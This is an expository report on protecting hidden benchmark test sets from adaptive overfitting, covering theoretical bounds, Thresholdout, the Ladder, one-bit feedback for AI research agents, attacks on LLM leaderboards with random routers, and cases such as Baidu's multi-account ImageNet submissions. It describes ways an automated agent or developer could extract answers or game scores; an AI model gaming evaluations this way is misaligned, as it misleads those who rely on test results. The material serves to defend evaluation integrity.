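Because the required n grows with the square root of k, the noise method can answer on the order of n² queries at a fixed error, ignoring logarithmic factors. Two results show that no practical method can do much better for arbitrary queries.

Hardt and Ullman (2014) proved in *Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard* that no computationally efficient method for answering queries from a test set of n items can stay accurate on about n³ adaptive queries. Their proof constructs an analyst who knows the population but not which items the owner drew. The analyst's main tool is a fingerprinting code, a scheme for watermarking copies of a film so that the studio can trace a pirated version to a buyer, even if several buyers mix their copies. Here the test items correspond to the buyers, and the owner's answers correspond to the pirated film.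 As long as the answers stay accurate, about n² queries reveal one test item, which the analyst then excludes from later queries. After nearly n rounds of this, only a handful of items remain unknown, and the analyst can easily find a query that the owner gets wrong.

Steinke and Ullman (2015) lowered the limit to order n² in *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery*. The older code had to restart after exposing each item. Their code adjusts as it runs, so order n² queries are enough to expose nearly all the items.

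Both proofs assume that one-way functions exist, which are functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Much of modern cryptography makes the same assumption, but nobody has proved it. The proofs need it because each query contains information about items outside the test, which the owner might use to work out the right answer without relying on the test items. The analyst therefore encrypts the queries so that the owner can read only the parts about test items, and such encryption exists if one-way functions do.

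An owner with unlimited computing time could break the encryption, and computationally inefficient methods can answer far more than n² queries. One of them, private multiplicative weights, keeps a running estimate of how common every possible item is and updates it only when it gives a bad answer. With N possible items, Bassily and colleagues show that about sqrt(log N) · log(k)/a³ test items are enough, so k can be exponentially large in n. But the running time is proportional to N. A 1,000-character prompt stored at eight bits per character has 2^8,000 possible values, so the method is infeasible for a test made of such prompts.

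Steinke and Ullman prove, without any cryptographic assumption, that no method can accurately answer on the order of n² queries, however much computing power it uses, if describing each item takes on the order of n² bits. If n is instead much larger than the number of possible items, the test set is practically a copy of the population, so there is little to overfit.

Lyu and Talwar (2024), in *Fingerprinting Codes Meet Geometry*, tightened the lower bound that applies even to inefficient methods. They prove that order sqrt(log N) · log(k)/a³ items, which are sufficient, are also necessary, up to a factor of log(1/a), for methods whose answers are accurate on both the test and the population. Their lower bound is weaker by a factor of 1/a for methods that are accurate only on the population, such as some that split the test into parts.

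A similar gap remains when the number of possible items is unlimited. The noise method uses about sqrt(k)/a² items, while the proven minimum for methods accurate only on the population is about sqrt(k)/a. For a tolerance of 10 points, these differ by a factor of 10 in the items needed, or 100 in the queries allowed. Lyu and Talwar leave open which figure is right, but they show that an attack with k queries can work with about a²k rounds of adaptation instead of k.

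The barrier is far higher than the budget. For a million items, n² is a trillion, but the budget in the table is only 21,000 queries. The budget scales as n²·a⁴, so the tolerance accounts for a factor of 10,000, and constants and logarithms account for the rest. Better mathematics might improve those constants, but no efficient method will make unlimited adaptive queries safe against every possible developer.

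### What changes if the developer isn't trying to break the test

All these guarantees hold against a worst-case analyst, who looks for the query with the largest error on the test set. The analyst in the barrier proofs even knows the whole population and tries only to make the owner's answers inaccurate. A developer improving a model doesn't behave like this, and competition results, covered later, show much less overfitting than the worst case.

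Some of the pessimism is still justified. Rogers and colleagues tested their upper bound on the root-mean-square error by simulating an attack on 5,000 random data points. The attacker asked how strongly each of k features matched a target, then combined the noisy answers into a single query, much like the majority vote in the previous section. Even with 50,000 queries, the bound was within a factor of 2.5 of the error the attack produced, so no future proof could lower it by more than that factor in the same setting.

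The counting bound has more room for improvement at sizes typical of safety tests. With 100 exact scores on 10,000 two-answer items, the weighted vote gains about 4 points, whereas the bound guarantees only that the error is below 21.5 points. The true worst case lies between the two. An owner who expects hostile developers, or who has to defend a score in a legal or regulatory dispute, should base the query budget on the guarantee. An owner who works with a few trusted developers can reasonably allow more queries, but then the published score has no proven error margin.

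Rogers and colleagues offer a compromise called Guess and Check, which is related to Thresholdout (covered in the next section). The owner splits the test set in two and uses one part to guess each answer and its error margin. If the guess holds on the other part, the owner publishes it, which uses very little of the budget. If not, the owner publishes a rounded score from the second part and checks later guesses more strictly. The budget therefore depends mainly on how often guesses fail, and the margins remain valid whatever the developer does.

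In one simulation with 30,000 data points, only four of 40,000 guesses failed. The guaranteed margin widened after each failure, from 6 points at the start to 17 by the end, and was almost always within a factor of two of the actual error. However, only about 200 of the 40,000 queries were adaptive ones designed to overfit. An AI agent that bases every submission on the last score could cause failures much more often, which would widen the margin sooner.

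## Choosing how much each submission is told

A cap of 100 queries can give away a little or a lot about a test, depending on what comes back each time. The counting argument from the earlier sections puts a number on this. If all the possible sequences of feedback could lead a developer to N different models, then with probability at least 1 − b every submitted model's score lies within

a = sqrt( (ln N + ln(2/b)) / (2n) )

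of its true score. Each yes-or-no answer can at most double N.

Yes-or-no answers reveal much less if one of the two answers is rare. Suppose a developer may submit up to 100 models to a test of 1,000 items, learns only whether each one passes a set threshold, and must stop after the fifth pass. The developer could then submit any of about 79 million possible models, compared with 2^100 if passes are unlimited, and the 95 percent error bound falls from 19.1 to 10.5 percentage points. With 10,000 queries and the same limit of five passes, the bound is still only 15 points, whereas unlimited passes would leave no guarantee. The bound depends on the logarithm of N, the number of possible models. For k queries and j passes, N is at most about k^j, so its logarithm grows in proportion to j but only with the logarithm of k. An owner should therefore set two budgets, a generous one for queries and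 a strict one for informative answers.

Nakkiran and Błasiok (2018), in *The Generic Holdout*, recommend this arrangement for scientists who explore a dataset before deciding what to test. The holdout returns only "true" or "false" for each hypothesis, not how well it fits. It can then reject a number of false hypotheses exponential in n, the size of the holdout, as long as the scientist stops after a few hypotheses have passed. They suggest keeping a separate holdout to measure how strong a confirmed result is. The owner of a safety test could likewise use one set of items for pass-or-fail answers during development and another for the published score.

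Dwork and colleagues had earlier described the reverse method, SparseValidate, which limits both the total number of queries and the number that fail. It suits a developer whose submissions nearly always pass. With either method, the stricter limit should apply to whichever answer is rarer, pass or fail.

### Thresholdout: paying only for overfitting

Some developers need a number, not a verdict. Thresholdout, also from Dwork and colleagues, gives one for every query but rarely takes it from the holdout. The developer has a training set, and each query asks for an average, such as a model's accuracy. The owner chooses a threshold T, a noise scale σ and a budget B for queries that reveal overfitting. The method then works as follows:

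1. Add Laplace noise of scale 2σ to T to get a working threshold.
2. When a query arrives, refuse it if B has run out.
3. Otherwise, compute the average on the training set and on the holdout. Compare the gap between them with the working threshold plus fresh noise of scale 4σ.
4. If the gap is no larger, return the training-set average.
5. If the gap is larger, return the holdout average plus noise of scale σ, reduce B by one, and draw new noise for the working threshold.

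These steps follow the paper's algorithm box and privacy proof. In the introduction, step 5 instead returns the *training-set* average with noise, which appears to be a slip.

Suppose T is 4 points and the noise is small. If a model scores 80 percent on the training set and 78.5 on the holdout, the developer gets back 80 and learns only that the two scores are close. If a later version scores 90 on the training set and 79 on the holdout, the developer gets back a score such as 79.3, and B falls by one.

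The noise makes the whole exchange differentially private, so the transfer theorem from the previous section applies. The required holdout size, n, grows with the logarithm of the total number of queries and, for large B, with roughly the square root of B. In principle, the number of queries can be exponential in n as long as B stays well below n².

The published constants are far too large for ordinary tests. With 100 queries, a tolerance of 10 points and 95 percent confidence, they require about 1.4 million holdout items for each unit of B. Dwork and colleagues say the constants in their proof are not meant for direct use, and they used looser ones in their own experiment.

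That experiment had 10,000 training points and 10,000 holdout points, each with 10,000 attributes. The attributes and labels were all random noise, so no classifier could truly be more than 50 percent accurate. The simulated analyst measured how each attribute correlated with the label on both sets. It kept the attributes whose correlations had the same sign and were large enough on both, then combined the 500 with the strongest training correlations into a classifier. With an ordinary holdout, the classifier's reported accuracy was over 63 percent on both sets.

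With Thresholdout, using a threshold of 4 points and noise of about 1 point, the overfitting to the holdout essentially disappeared. Most of the correlations the analyst asked for were close to their training values, so Thresholdout returned the training values, and the analyst's choice of attributes depended very little on the holdout. In a second version, where 20 attributes did carry a weak signal, the analyst still found a good classifier. The experiment supports the method in a case where the formal guarantee does not apply, but the analyst was following a standard recipe and not trying to defeat the method.

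A developer whose models often overfit will use up B quickly, a point Nakkiran and Błasiok make in favor of their own method, under which failed hypotheses use up very little of the budget. A developer can also use up B on purpose by submitting models that have memorized the training set. If several teams share a holdout, the owner should give each team its own share of B.

Thresholdout can work without a training set. Dwork and colleagues note that it uses the training average only as a guess at the answer, and that guesses from any other source would do. A benchmark with public practice prompts could use a model's score on them as the guess. B would then fall only when the model did noticeably better or worse on the hidden prompts than on the public ones.

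### The Ladder: publishing only clear improvements

A leaderboard only needs to report the best score so far, not the score of every submission. Blum and Hardt based their Ladder algorithm on this observation. The organizer picks a step size η and publishes a new score, rounded to a multiple of η, only if it beats the published best by more than η. Any other submission gets back the existing best score. With a step of 5 points and a published best of 80, a model that scores 84 gets back 80, and one that scores 86 gets back 85.

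Scores run from 0 to 1, so there can be only about 1/η improvements. To describe everything the developer has learned, one needs only the time and value of each improvement, which makes ln N about (1/η)·ln(4k/η). A smaller step lets the leaderboard follow the best model more closely but allows more improvements, and so more overfitting. Balancing the two effects gives an error of order

(log(k)/n)^(1/3),

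ignoring a further logarithm of n.

For 10,000 items and 95 percent confidence, the Ladder's full bound is about 15.0 points after 100 submissions and 17.3 points after 10,000. Rounding every score to the nearest 5 points gives almost the same bound after 100 submissions, 14.9 points, but no guarantee after 10,000 submissions, so the Ladder is mainly useful when there are many submissions. It also avoids the barrier near n² queries, which applies to methods that must answer every query accurately.

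Blum and Hardt prove that no leaderboard can have an error below order sqrt(log(k)/n), even if nobody adapts. The Shaky Ladder, a later noisy version, closes part of the gap. Its error is of order n^(−2/5), according to Allouah and Duchi.

A fixed step is hard to choose in advance, so Blum and Hardt also offer a version without one. It publishes a new score if the gain over the previous best exceeds one standard error of the difference between the two models on the same items. If the models disagree on 40 of 1,000 items, the new one has to get about seven more right. The rule resembles a significance test at the 15 percent level, but Blum and Hardt call it a heuristic because the test's assumptions fail once developers adapt.

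They tested this version against the majority vote described earlier, on a leaderboard with 4,000 random labels. The attacker voted with only the random sheets that set a new record, since the others revealed nothing useful. Each record makes the next one less likely, so k random sheets produce only about log(k) records. The final score was no more inflated than the expected best score among k random sheets.

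They also replayed 1,785 submissions by 200 teams to a Kaggle competition on photo quality. The Ladder's rankings were nearly the same as Kaggle's. In the top ten of the final ranking, the teams in sixth and eighth place swapped, and on the public leaderboard the teams in fifth to seventh place changed order. None of these differences was statistically significant. The competition had little overfitting, so the replay is evidence that the Ladder does little harm to a ranking, but it doesn't test whether the Ladder protects a ranking from overfitting. It also can't show how the teams would have worked with less feedback, since they had seen Kaggle's full scores when they built their models.

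An organizer can run one Ladder for each team or one for each rank on the leaderboard. Running one for each team assumes that no team opens extra accounts.

### A step-forward attack on small tests

Chaibub Neto and colleagues, who worked on biomedical prediction contests, found that the Ladder can fail badly when the test is small. Their attacker has a list of features, such as measurements from brain scans, and wants to predict a number for each patient. In the first round it builds one model per feature and submits them all. The last submission to change the published score must have used a feature that predicts the hidden answers comparatively well. In the second round the attacker pairs that feature with each of the others, submits a model for each pair, and again notes the last change. It adds one feature in every round.

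One simulation used 120 data points and 1,000 features, none of which had any real connection to the answers. The points were split about equally among a training set, the leaderboard and a final test, so the leaderboard had about 40 points. After ten rounds, or about 10,000 submissions, the mean squared error on the leaderboard was about 0.4. The expected error on new data was about 1, the same as from predicting the average every time.

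This is consistent with the Ladder's guarantee, which applies to scores with a fixed range and is too weak to be useful for 40 items. But it shows that the timing of an improvement also reveals information. Picking one feature out of 1,000 takes about 10 bits, so ten rounds can extract about 100 bits from those 40 items. A simpler attack, which submitted each feature once and combined the 30 that seemed best, had little effect on the Ladder.

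Requiring stronger evidence of improvement reduced the overfitting. Chaibub Neto and colleagues also propose a variant called LadderBoot to hide when a submission improves. For each submission, it draws b new random resamples of the test items and publishes the average score across them instead of the actual score. With b = 10, the random variation usually concealed the changes the attacker was looking for, but with b = 100 or more it did not.

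An attacker can still submit the same model many times and average the results. Chaibub Neto and colleagues therefore advise organizers to reject duplicates and near-duplicates, or to keep a cap on submissions. They suggest that an organizer who would otherwise allow three submissions might be able to allow 30 or 300 with one of these methods, though these figures are illustrations rather than results. To choose the cap, they recommend that organizers attack their own leaderboard before the contest opens and set the limit well below the point where overfitting appears. Such a trial is probably the best guide available for tests with only a few hundred items, where the proven bounds are nearly useless.

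### One bit per submission

The Ladder publishes the size of each improvement. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) tests whether AI research agents need that much information. An agent running on Claude Opus edited a training script, trained a model and submitted it for scoring. In one condition the agent received the full score, and in the other it learned only whether the model had beaten the previous best. The eight tasks included predicting income from census data, classifying images, modeling language, generating images and predicting which of two chatbot replies people prefer.

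Bertran and colleagues found that the agents with one-bit feedback did as well as those with full scores, or slightly better, on all eight tasks. They measured performance on data the agents could not query, with three runs per condition. They attribute the result to the agents mostly choosing between quite different strategies, whose effects are large enough to show up in a yes-or-no answer.

One-bit feedback also gives a much better guarantee. Bertran and colleagues fixed a budget of 50 queries and at most seven improvements before each run. The first submission always counts as an improvement, so its score involves no adaptation. By the seventh, the other six improvements could have fallen anywhere among the remaining 49 submissions, which allows C(49, 6), or about 14 million, different histories. With N_j for the number of histories at improvement j, and the 5 percent chance of failure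 split equally among the seven, the error bound is

ε_j = sqrt( ln( 2·N_j·7/0.05 ) / (2n) ).

For 5,000 items this is 2.4 points at the first improvement, where N_1 = 1, and 4.7 points at the seventh. The table compares it with other kinds of feedback for the same 5,000 items, 50 queries and 95 percent confidence. The one-bit rows cover the models that counted as improvements, and the Ladder row covers the best score so far.

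| Feedback on each submission | Error bound (points) |
|---|---|
| None until all 50 models are in | 2.8 |
| "Improved" or not, at most 7 improvements | 4.7 |
| "Improved" or not, no limit on improvements | 6.1 |
| Score rounded to the nearest 5 points | 15.0 |
| Ladder with a step of 6.5 points | 18.5 |
| Exact score on a fresh slice of 100 items | 19.5 |
| Exact score on all items | 20.7 |

A sharper inequality narrows the margin for classifiers whose accuracy is far from 50 percent. On an image task with 5,000 test items and a final accuracy of about 94 percent, the interval ran from 2.5 points below the score to 2.0 points above it. Across the five classification tasks, the scores differed from those on the separate data by at most 1.9 points, well inside the guaranteed margins.

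The guarantee depends on three conditions. The owner must fix both budgets before the run, because choosing them afterward to suit the results would invalidate the calculation. The agent must have had no other access to the test data, such as seeing the items in training. The owner should publish the final score only after the run ends. If a later project reuses the items, that score and everything else the first project learned count as feedback.

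The limit on improvements also stops a developer who controls individual answers from recovering the answer key one item at a time, because the run would end after seven gains. But any improvement counts, so small genuine gains can also use up the seven. Requiring a minimum gain, as the Ladder does, would keep small gains from counting toward the limit.

The agents with full scores didn't overfit noticeably either. So the experiment shows that one-bit feedback didn't reduce performance, but not that it prevented overfitting. The agents also had neutral instructions to try a range of approaches and choose among them by the metric. Losing full scores might hurt an agent more if it is working on a nearly perfect model, where only tiny gains remain. Even so, for an owner who lets AI agents query a hidden test, one-bit feedback with a limit on improvements looks like the best starting point, because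 it cuts the proven error by about three-quarters compared with exact scores.

### Several criteria at once

Safety reports usually contain more than one score. A developer may want separate scores for weapons, self-harm and fraud, as well as the rate at which the model refused harmless requests. The Ladder works because it reveals a new score only when a submission sets a record. With several criteria, there are many possible records, because a model can be the best for someone who cares mostly about fraud without being the best overall.

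Allouah and Duchi calculated how large a test set must be when users can ask for the best score so far under any weighting of the criteria, such as 70 percent weapons and 30 percent fraud. For a fixed accuracy and a fixed number of criteria, the required size grows only as log(k), where k is the number of submissions, as it does for models chosen in advance. Once the number of criteria reaches a constant times log(k), the required size grows as sqrt(k), the same rate as for answering k arbitrary adaptive queries. Between these two cases, the extra test data needed because of adaptivity grows exponentially with the number of criteria.

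The constants in the theorem are unknown, so we can't use it to calculate how many categories would put a real benchmark past the threshold. A report with a dozen categories isn't necessarily past it, even though the logarithm of 1,000 is only about 7.

The cost depends on what Allouah and Duchi call frontier capacity, which is the length of the longest possible sequence of models in which each model beats all the earlier ones by a set margin under some weighting of the criteria. Their example scores three models on two criteria, and lower scores are better. The criteria could be the share of dangerous requests a model answers and the share of harmless requests it refuses.

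| Model | First criterion | Second criterion | Equal weights | Second criterion only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

Under equal weights, model 2 beats model 1 by 0.1 and model 3 is no improvement, so an ordinary leaderboard would reveal nothing about model 3. But for a user who looks only at the second criterion, model 3 beats both earlier models by at least 0.3, so a leaderboard with adjustable weights has to reveal something about all three.

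An attacker can exploit this by designing each submission to be the best under a different weighting. The leaderboard then has to reveal each submission's score, including the part due to chance, and the attacker can combine the lucky ones as in the majority vote. In one simulation with 36 criteria and 2,000 test items, the leaderboard revealed the scores of all 4,095 of the attacker's random predictors. The error was more than four times as large as with a single weighting.

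Allouah and Duchi prove that the cost still reaches order sqrt(k) if the leaderboard withholds scores and announces only which model is best. The attacker submits models in pairs, one with an unknown score and one with a score it has chosen, and uses binary search on the winners to find the unknown score.

Limiting the comparisons helps much more. If users may compare models on one criterion at a time but not on mixtures, the frontier capacity for d criteria and a margin γ is only 1 + d/γ, with 1/γ rounded down. For 12 hazard categories and a margin of 5 points, that is 241, compared with 21 for a single score. This is still many possible releases, but the number grows linearly with the number of categories, not exponentially. An owner who must report by category can therefore keep the capacity much lower by running a separate Ladder for each category instead of publishing complete sets of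 scores.

When mixtures are necessary, Allouah and Duchi offer the Frontier Ladder. It keeps a list of published score profiles, each with one score per criterion. For a new submission, it finds the weighting under which the model would improve most on the list. If that improvement exceeds a noisy threshold, like the one in Thresholdout, it adds noise to the model's profile and publishes the noisy profile on the list. It then answers the user's request from the list alone.

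The method has to check every weighting, not just the one the user asked for. Suppose the list contains a model with losses of 0 and 1 on two criteria, and a new model has losses of 1 and 0. A user who cares only about the first criterion would gain nothing from the new model, but the next user might care only about the second, on which the new model is perfect.

The Frontier Ladder mainly settles a theoretical question. For two criteria and a tolerance of 10 points, the published limit on the number of releases is about 160,000, so with a few hundred submissions, the method has not been proven to make fewer releases than answering each one would. Allouah and Duchi leave open whether a simpler method could work at realistic test sizes.

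### Attacks on four language-model benchmarks

To see whether the problem arises with real data, Allouah and Duchi attacked archived results from four benchmarks. They picked two language models that made different mistakes and built thousands of routers that randomly assigned each prompt to one of the two. The final router, which was the only adaptive submission, sent each prompt to whichever model most of the promising routers had chosen.

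The attacker saw one of two kinds of feedback. With scalar feedback, the leaderboard published a router's overall score only when that score set a new record. With Pareto feedback, it published a router's score on every task unless an earlier submission was at least as good on all the tasks and better on at least one. The table shows how often, in 250 trials, the final router came first among the genuine models on the reused items but not on held-out items.

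| Benchmark | Tasks or categories | Reused items | False winners, Pareto | False winners, scalar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 5 | 1,064 | 93% | 56% |
| LiveBench | 6 | 204 | 88% | 76% |
| HELM Lite | 10 | 2,721 | 99% | 1% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 6 | 1,278 | 100% | 61% |
| Average | | | 95% | 49% |

The final router did not rank first on the held-out items in any trial. On HELM Capabilities, Pareto feedback released the scores of about 1,018 random routers on average, while scalar feedback released the scores of about two. The 90th percentile across trials of the gap between published and held-out scores, averaged over the benchmarks, was 8.4 points with Pareto feedback and 4.1 with scalar feedback.

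The 49 percent figure is not a fair measure of the Ladder, because any new record counted here, however small. When Allouah and Duchi required a gain of more than half a point on HELM Capabilities, false winners fell to 8 percent with scalar feedback but only to 67 percent with Pareto feedback. Larger margins reduced them further but eventually hid real improvements.

The attacks used 2,048 submissions on LiveBench and 32,768 on the other benchmarks. Few human teams would submit that many models, but an automated agent could if nothing stopped it. Running these routers takes very little compute once each of the two models has answered every prompt.

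None of this shows how often the problem arises in ordinary development. Developers trying to build better models don't submit random routers, and their models may be too similar for many of them to rank first under some weighting. Allouah and Duchi say that an answer would require tracing which comparisons guided later models and checking whether the gains persist on fresh items. A benchmark owner could collect the evidence for the tracing by recording every category score it releases, who received it, and which submission came next.

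## Learning from submission caps in competitions and benchmarks

Competitions and public benchmarks have long capped submissions, and some have kept enough unused data to check whether their scores generalized. Their records show how much ordinary developers overfit a test, and what happened when someone ignored the cap or found a way around it.

### What organizers allow

*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, by Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, describes how Kaggle combines a daily submission cap with two leaderboards. Kaggle randomly divides the test items into a public and a private part, then gives contestants all the items without labels and without saying which part each one is in. Contestants see their score on the public part after each submission. Only the private scores determine the winner, and they stay hidden until the contest ends. The cap varies between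 contests, as does the size of the public part, which ranges from 50 to 530,455 items in the accuracy-scored contests the paper lists.

The ImageNet benchmark's official test set has 100,000 photos. Researchers download the photos, label them with their own models and upload the answers to a server for scoring. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) explain in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* that publishing the labels would have left too much room for overfitting, while running everyone's software on secret photos was infeasible at that scale. The server stays open after each year's contest, and ImageNet limits researchers to two submissions a week.

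MS MARCO, a set of search-engine benchmarks from Microsoft, has a tighter cap. Each group may submit two systems a month, and only one of them may be a minor variation, such as a new random seed (Craswell, Mitra and colleagues, 2021, *MS MARCO*). The organizers also make every submission public, so anyone can see which groups submit often.

The gain from the majority vote described earlier depends on the ratio of queries to items, so the last column of this table gives the fairest comparison of the caps. The Kaggle row covers the cervical-scan contest that Whitehill attacked.

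| Test | Cap | Feedback | Scored items | Items per submission allowed in a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaggle cervical scans | 5 a day | Log-loss | 512 | 3 |
| MS MARCO document ranking | 2 a month | Ranking score | 5,793 | 2,900 |
| ImageNet server | 2 a week | Error rate | 100,000 | 12,000 |

Whitehill recovered every label in 20 days under the Kaggle cap. Under ImageNet's cap, making even one submission for every hundred photos would take nearly ten years.

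### Baidu's extra submissions to ImageNet

In 2015 a team at the Chinese technology company Baidu announced the best ImageNet result up to then. *Deep Image* (Wu, Yan and colleagues, 2015) reported a top-5 error of 4.58 percent, compared with 4.82 percent for Google and 4.94 percent for Microsoft. Baidu's lead over Google was 240 photos out of 100,000.

In May 2015, ImageNet (2015) announced that one group had evaded the submission cap by creating multiple accounts. A fuller notice from ImageNet (2015) named Baidu and reported that the team had used at least 30 accounts to make at least 200 submissions between November 28, 2014 and May 13, 2015, including more than 40 in five days in March. The cap allowed about 48 over the whole period. The organizers noticed the irregularities only on May 14. Before then, Russakovsky and colleagues had written that they had never had a problem with researchers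 abusing the system.

ImageNet told Baidu's team that its results were not directly comparable with other groups' and asked it to make no submissions for 12 months. The request also covered the contests for locating and detecting objects, because they shared some of the same data. About 77 percent of the photos used to validate and test detection systems came from the older localization sets, according to Russakovsky and colleagues. An owner who reuses items in several tests should count queries to all those tests against one budget.

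The team apologized for what it called a mistake. According to AIwire (2015), Baidu's own inquiry found that a team leader had directed junior engineers to exceed the limit, and the company dismissed Ren Wu, who had signed the apology.

ImageNet described two ways extra submissions could help: a team can pick the luckiest of many similar models, or use the test scores to decide which methods to develop further. If all the models were equally good and made unrelated errors, the highest test score among 48 would exceed their true score by about 0.15 percentage points on average, and the highest among 200 by about 0.18. The extra submissions would have added only about 0.03 points this way, so picking the luckiest model probably doesn't explain the whole 0.24-point lead over Google.

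The gain from using test scores to guide research is much harder to bound. The counting argument allows an error of up to 5.3 points after 48 exact scores and 10.7 after 200. These are worst cases, but even the smaller one is more than 20 times the disputed lead, so obeying the cap would not have proved that the lead was real. In practice, the cap was more useful for giving every team the same number of tries, and Baidu removed that basis for comparison by exceeding the cap.

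### Ten thousand scores on 100 ARC tasks

ARC-AGI tests whether a program can work out the rule behind a few pairs of colored grids and apply it to a new grid. *ARC Prize 2024: Technical Report* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) acknowledges that four competitions had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks.

That is far too many for a useful guarantee. Even if contestants had written all 10,000 programs before seeing any scores, the 95 percent error bound would be 25 points, and with adaptive submissions the counting argument gives no bound. The actual overfitting was probably much smaller. An answer is a whole grid of colored cells, so random guesses are almost never right and a vote among them is useless. Contestants also can't see the private tasks, but they could write a program that does well only if the tasks have a certain feature, and learn from its score whether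 they do.

ARC-AGI-2, released in 2025 to replace the contest's earlier test, has one hidden set of 120 tasks for scores during the contest and another of the same size for the final ranking. Separating the sets limits what contestants can learn about the tasks that decide the prizes, even if they submit very often.

### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena asks visitors to compare replies from two anonymous chatbots and ranks the chatbots by the votes. Visitors keep supplying new prompts, so a developer has no fixed set of items to overfit. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the ranking was distorted anyway, because a few companies could test many variants privately and disclose only the scores they liked. The researchers identified 27 private variants that Meta tested before releasing Llama 4.

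The highest rating among 27 equally good variants would be, on average, about two standard errors above their true rating. LMArena, which runs the site, replied that every developer may submit models for testing, and that it is not unfair if some choose to submit more than others. It also said that it publishes scores only for released models, which stops companies from simply reporting their best test result.

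That reply answers the concern about luck only if the published rating comes from votes cast after the company made its choice. If a fifth of the votes are older, about a fifth of the inflation remains. Fresh votes also don't correct grader error, such as voters giving too much weight to a variant's style. A limit on private variants would reduce both problems, as would publishing the result of every variant tested.

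### Checking old scores on fresh items

The cases so far show how scores can go wrong, but not how often. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) describes a lingering suspicion that deep learning had overfitted to the standard image tests, and perhaps even to those on Kaggle. Scoring the same models on new test items is the direct way to check.

For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues repeated the original procedures for collecting photos to build new test sets for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photos in ten categories. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet. But the models that did best on the old photos generally did best on the new ones, and each point gained on the old test corresponded to more than a point on the new one. If developers had mostly been fitting the old photos, recent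 models would have gained less on the new photos. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new photos were slightly harder.

This is strong evidence that heavy reuse need not ruin a ranking, because no cap applied. The labels are public for both CIFAR-10's test photos and the 50,000 validation photos used in the ImageNet comparison. However, a score can be 11 points higher than it would be on new photos even when the ranking stays the same, and a safety test with a pass mark depends on the score. Roelofs and colleagues add that when a test set is built from scratch, it is hard to tell whether a drop in scores comes from overfitting or from a change in the items.

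Their own study of Kaggle largely avoids that problem, because most contests assign items to the public and private parts at random. They examined 120 classification contests, each with at least 1,000 submissions, and used the difference between public and private scores to estimate overfitting. For contests scored by accuracy, they compared the scores for all submissions, then for the top 10 percent, and then tested whether the gaps were larger than chance would produce. They found little or no overfitting in most contests. The results were less clear for the best submissions, but any effect was typically below 1 percentage point of accuracy.

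How much this shows about a single contest depends on the contest's size. The table covers the four contests that Roelofs and colleagues analyzed most closely. For a model with 80 percent accuracy, the last column gives the smallest gap between its two scores that would stand out from chance, taken as two standard deviations.

| Contest | Submissions | Public items | Private items | Detectable gap (points) |
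|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voting outcomes | 35,247 | 696 | 696 | 4.3 |
| Speech recognition | 24,263 | 3,171 | 155,365 | 1.4 |
| Insurance purchases | 24,532 | 59,657 | 139,199 | 0.4 |
| Product images | 5,859 | 530,455 | 1,237,727 | 0.1 |

The contest on voting outcomes is the closest in size to many safety tests, and it could have had 3 or 4 points of overfitting that nobody could distinguish from luck. Widespread overfitting of that size would show up across many contests as public scores that were consistently too high. But the owner of one 1,000-item test can't infer from these results that the test's scores are accurate to within a point.

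MS MARCO's check for overfitting had the same weakness. Craswell and colleagues had every participant's system also answer 45 searches that did not count toward the public score. The system that ranked first on the public leaderboard had an expected rank between third and sixth on those searches, depending on the labels and the scoring rule. The researchers thought a system that led only by overfitting would not have stayed in the top five of forty with the benchmark's usual labels. The leading system's makers had submitted only twice, while the most active institution had submitted 12 times. But 45 searches were too few to rule out moderate overfitting. Craswell and colleagues also warn that groups can overfit collectively by sharing code and combining whatever has scored well, even if each group obeys the cap.

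### Contests in which public scores misled

A 2014 Kaggle contest run by particle physicists gives a clear example of overfitting. Contestants had to separate simulated Higgs boson decays from background events. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (Rousseau and Ustyuzhanin, 2020) reports that the team in first place on the public leaderboard finished eighth. The team had said that it tuned its parameters semi-automatically to raise its public score. When the organizers plotted the team's score against the share of background events it let through, the public curve had a sharp peak that the private curve lacked. The winner credited careful cross-validation, repeatedly setting aside part of the training data for testing.

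In other contests, the public and private items differed in kind. Roelofs and colleagues attribute the gap between public and private scores to this difference or to very small test sets in most of the contests where it was unusually large. For example, the organizers of a contest on decoding brain activity split test data from seven people by person instead of at random.

*Kaggle Chronicles* (Bönisch and Losaria, 2025) describes a contest to forecast sales at Walmart. Many leading teams multiplied their forecasts by 1.02 to 1.05, which improved their public scores because sales had been rising. The trend did not continue in the period used for the final ranking, and some teams from the public top 100 fell far down the ranking while others rose by 1,000 to 5,000 places. More test items from the public period would not have exposed the mistake, because the multiplier worked for that period.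 A safety test has the same weakness if misusers change their methods after the test's owner has collected the prompts.

Across Kaggle contests, Bönisch and Losaria find an average gap of about 5 to 10 percent of the range of public scores. This measures something different from the more reassuring result from Roelofs and colleagues. It ignores the direction of the gap, so a team whose private score is better than its public score adds to the average just as an overfitted one does. It also includes the effects of chance and of differences between the public and private items. In the photo-quality contest that Blum and Hardt replayed, for example, the leading submissions did slightly worse on the public items than on the private ones, apparently because more of the hard photos were in the public part.

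### Why most competitors overfit so little

One explanation is that competitors submit similar models. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania et al.) found that ImageNet models agree with each other far more than their accuracy alone would imply, as do models produced by large automated searches over settings.

When models make similar errors, luck inflates the best score less. Suppose 100 models, each with a true accuracy of 90 percent, are tested on 1,000 items. If their errors are unrelated, two models typically differ on 180 items, meaning one is right and the other wrong, and the best score will be about 2.4 points too high on average. If two models typically differ on only 40 items, their scores vary less relative to each other, and the best score will be about 1.1 points too high.

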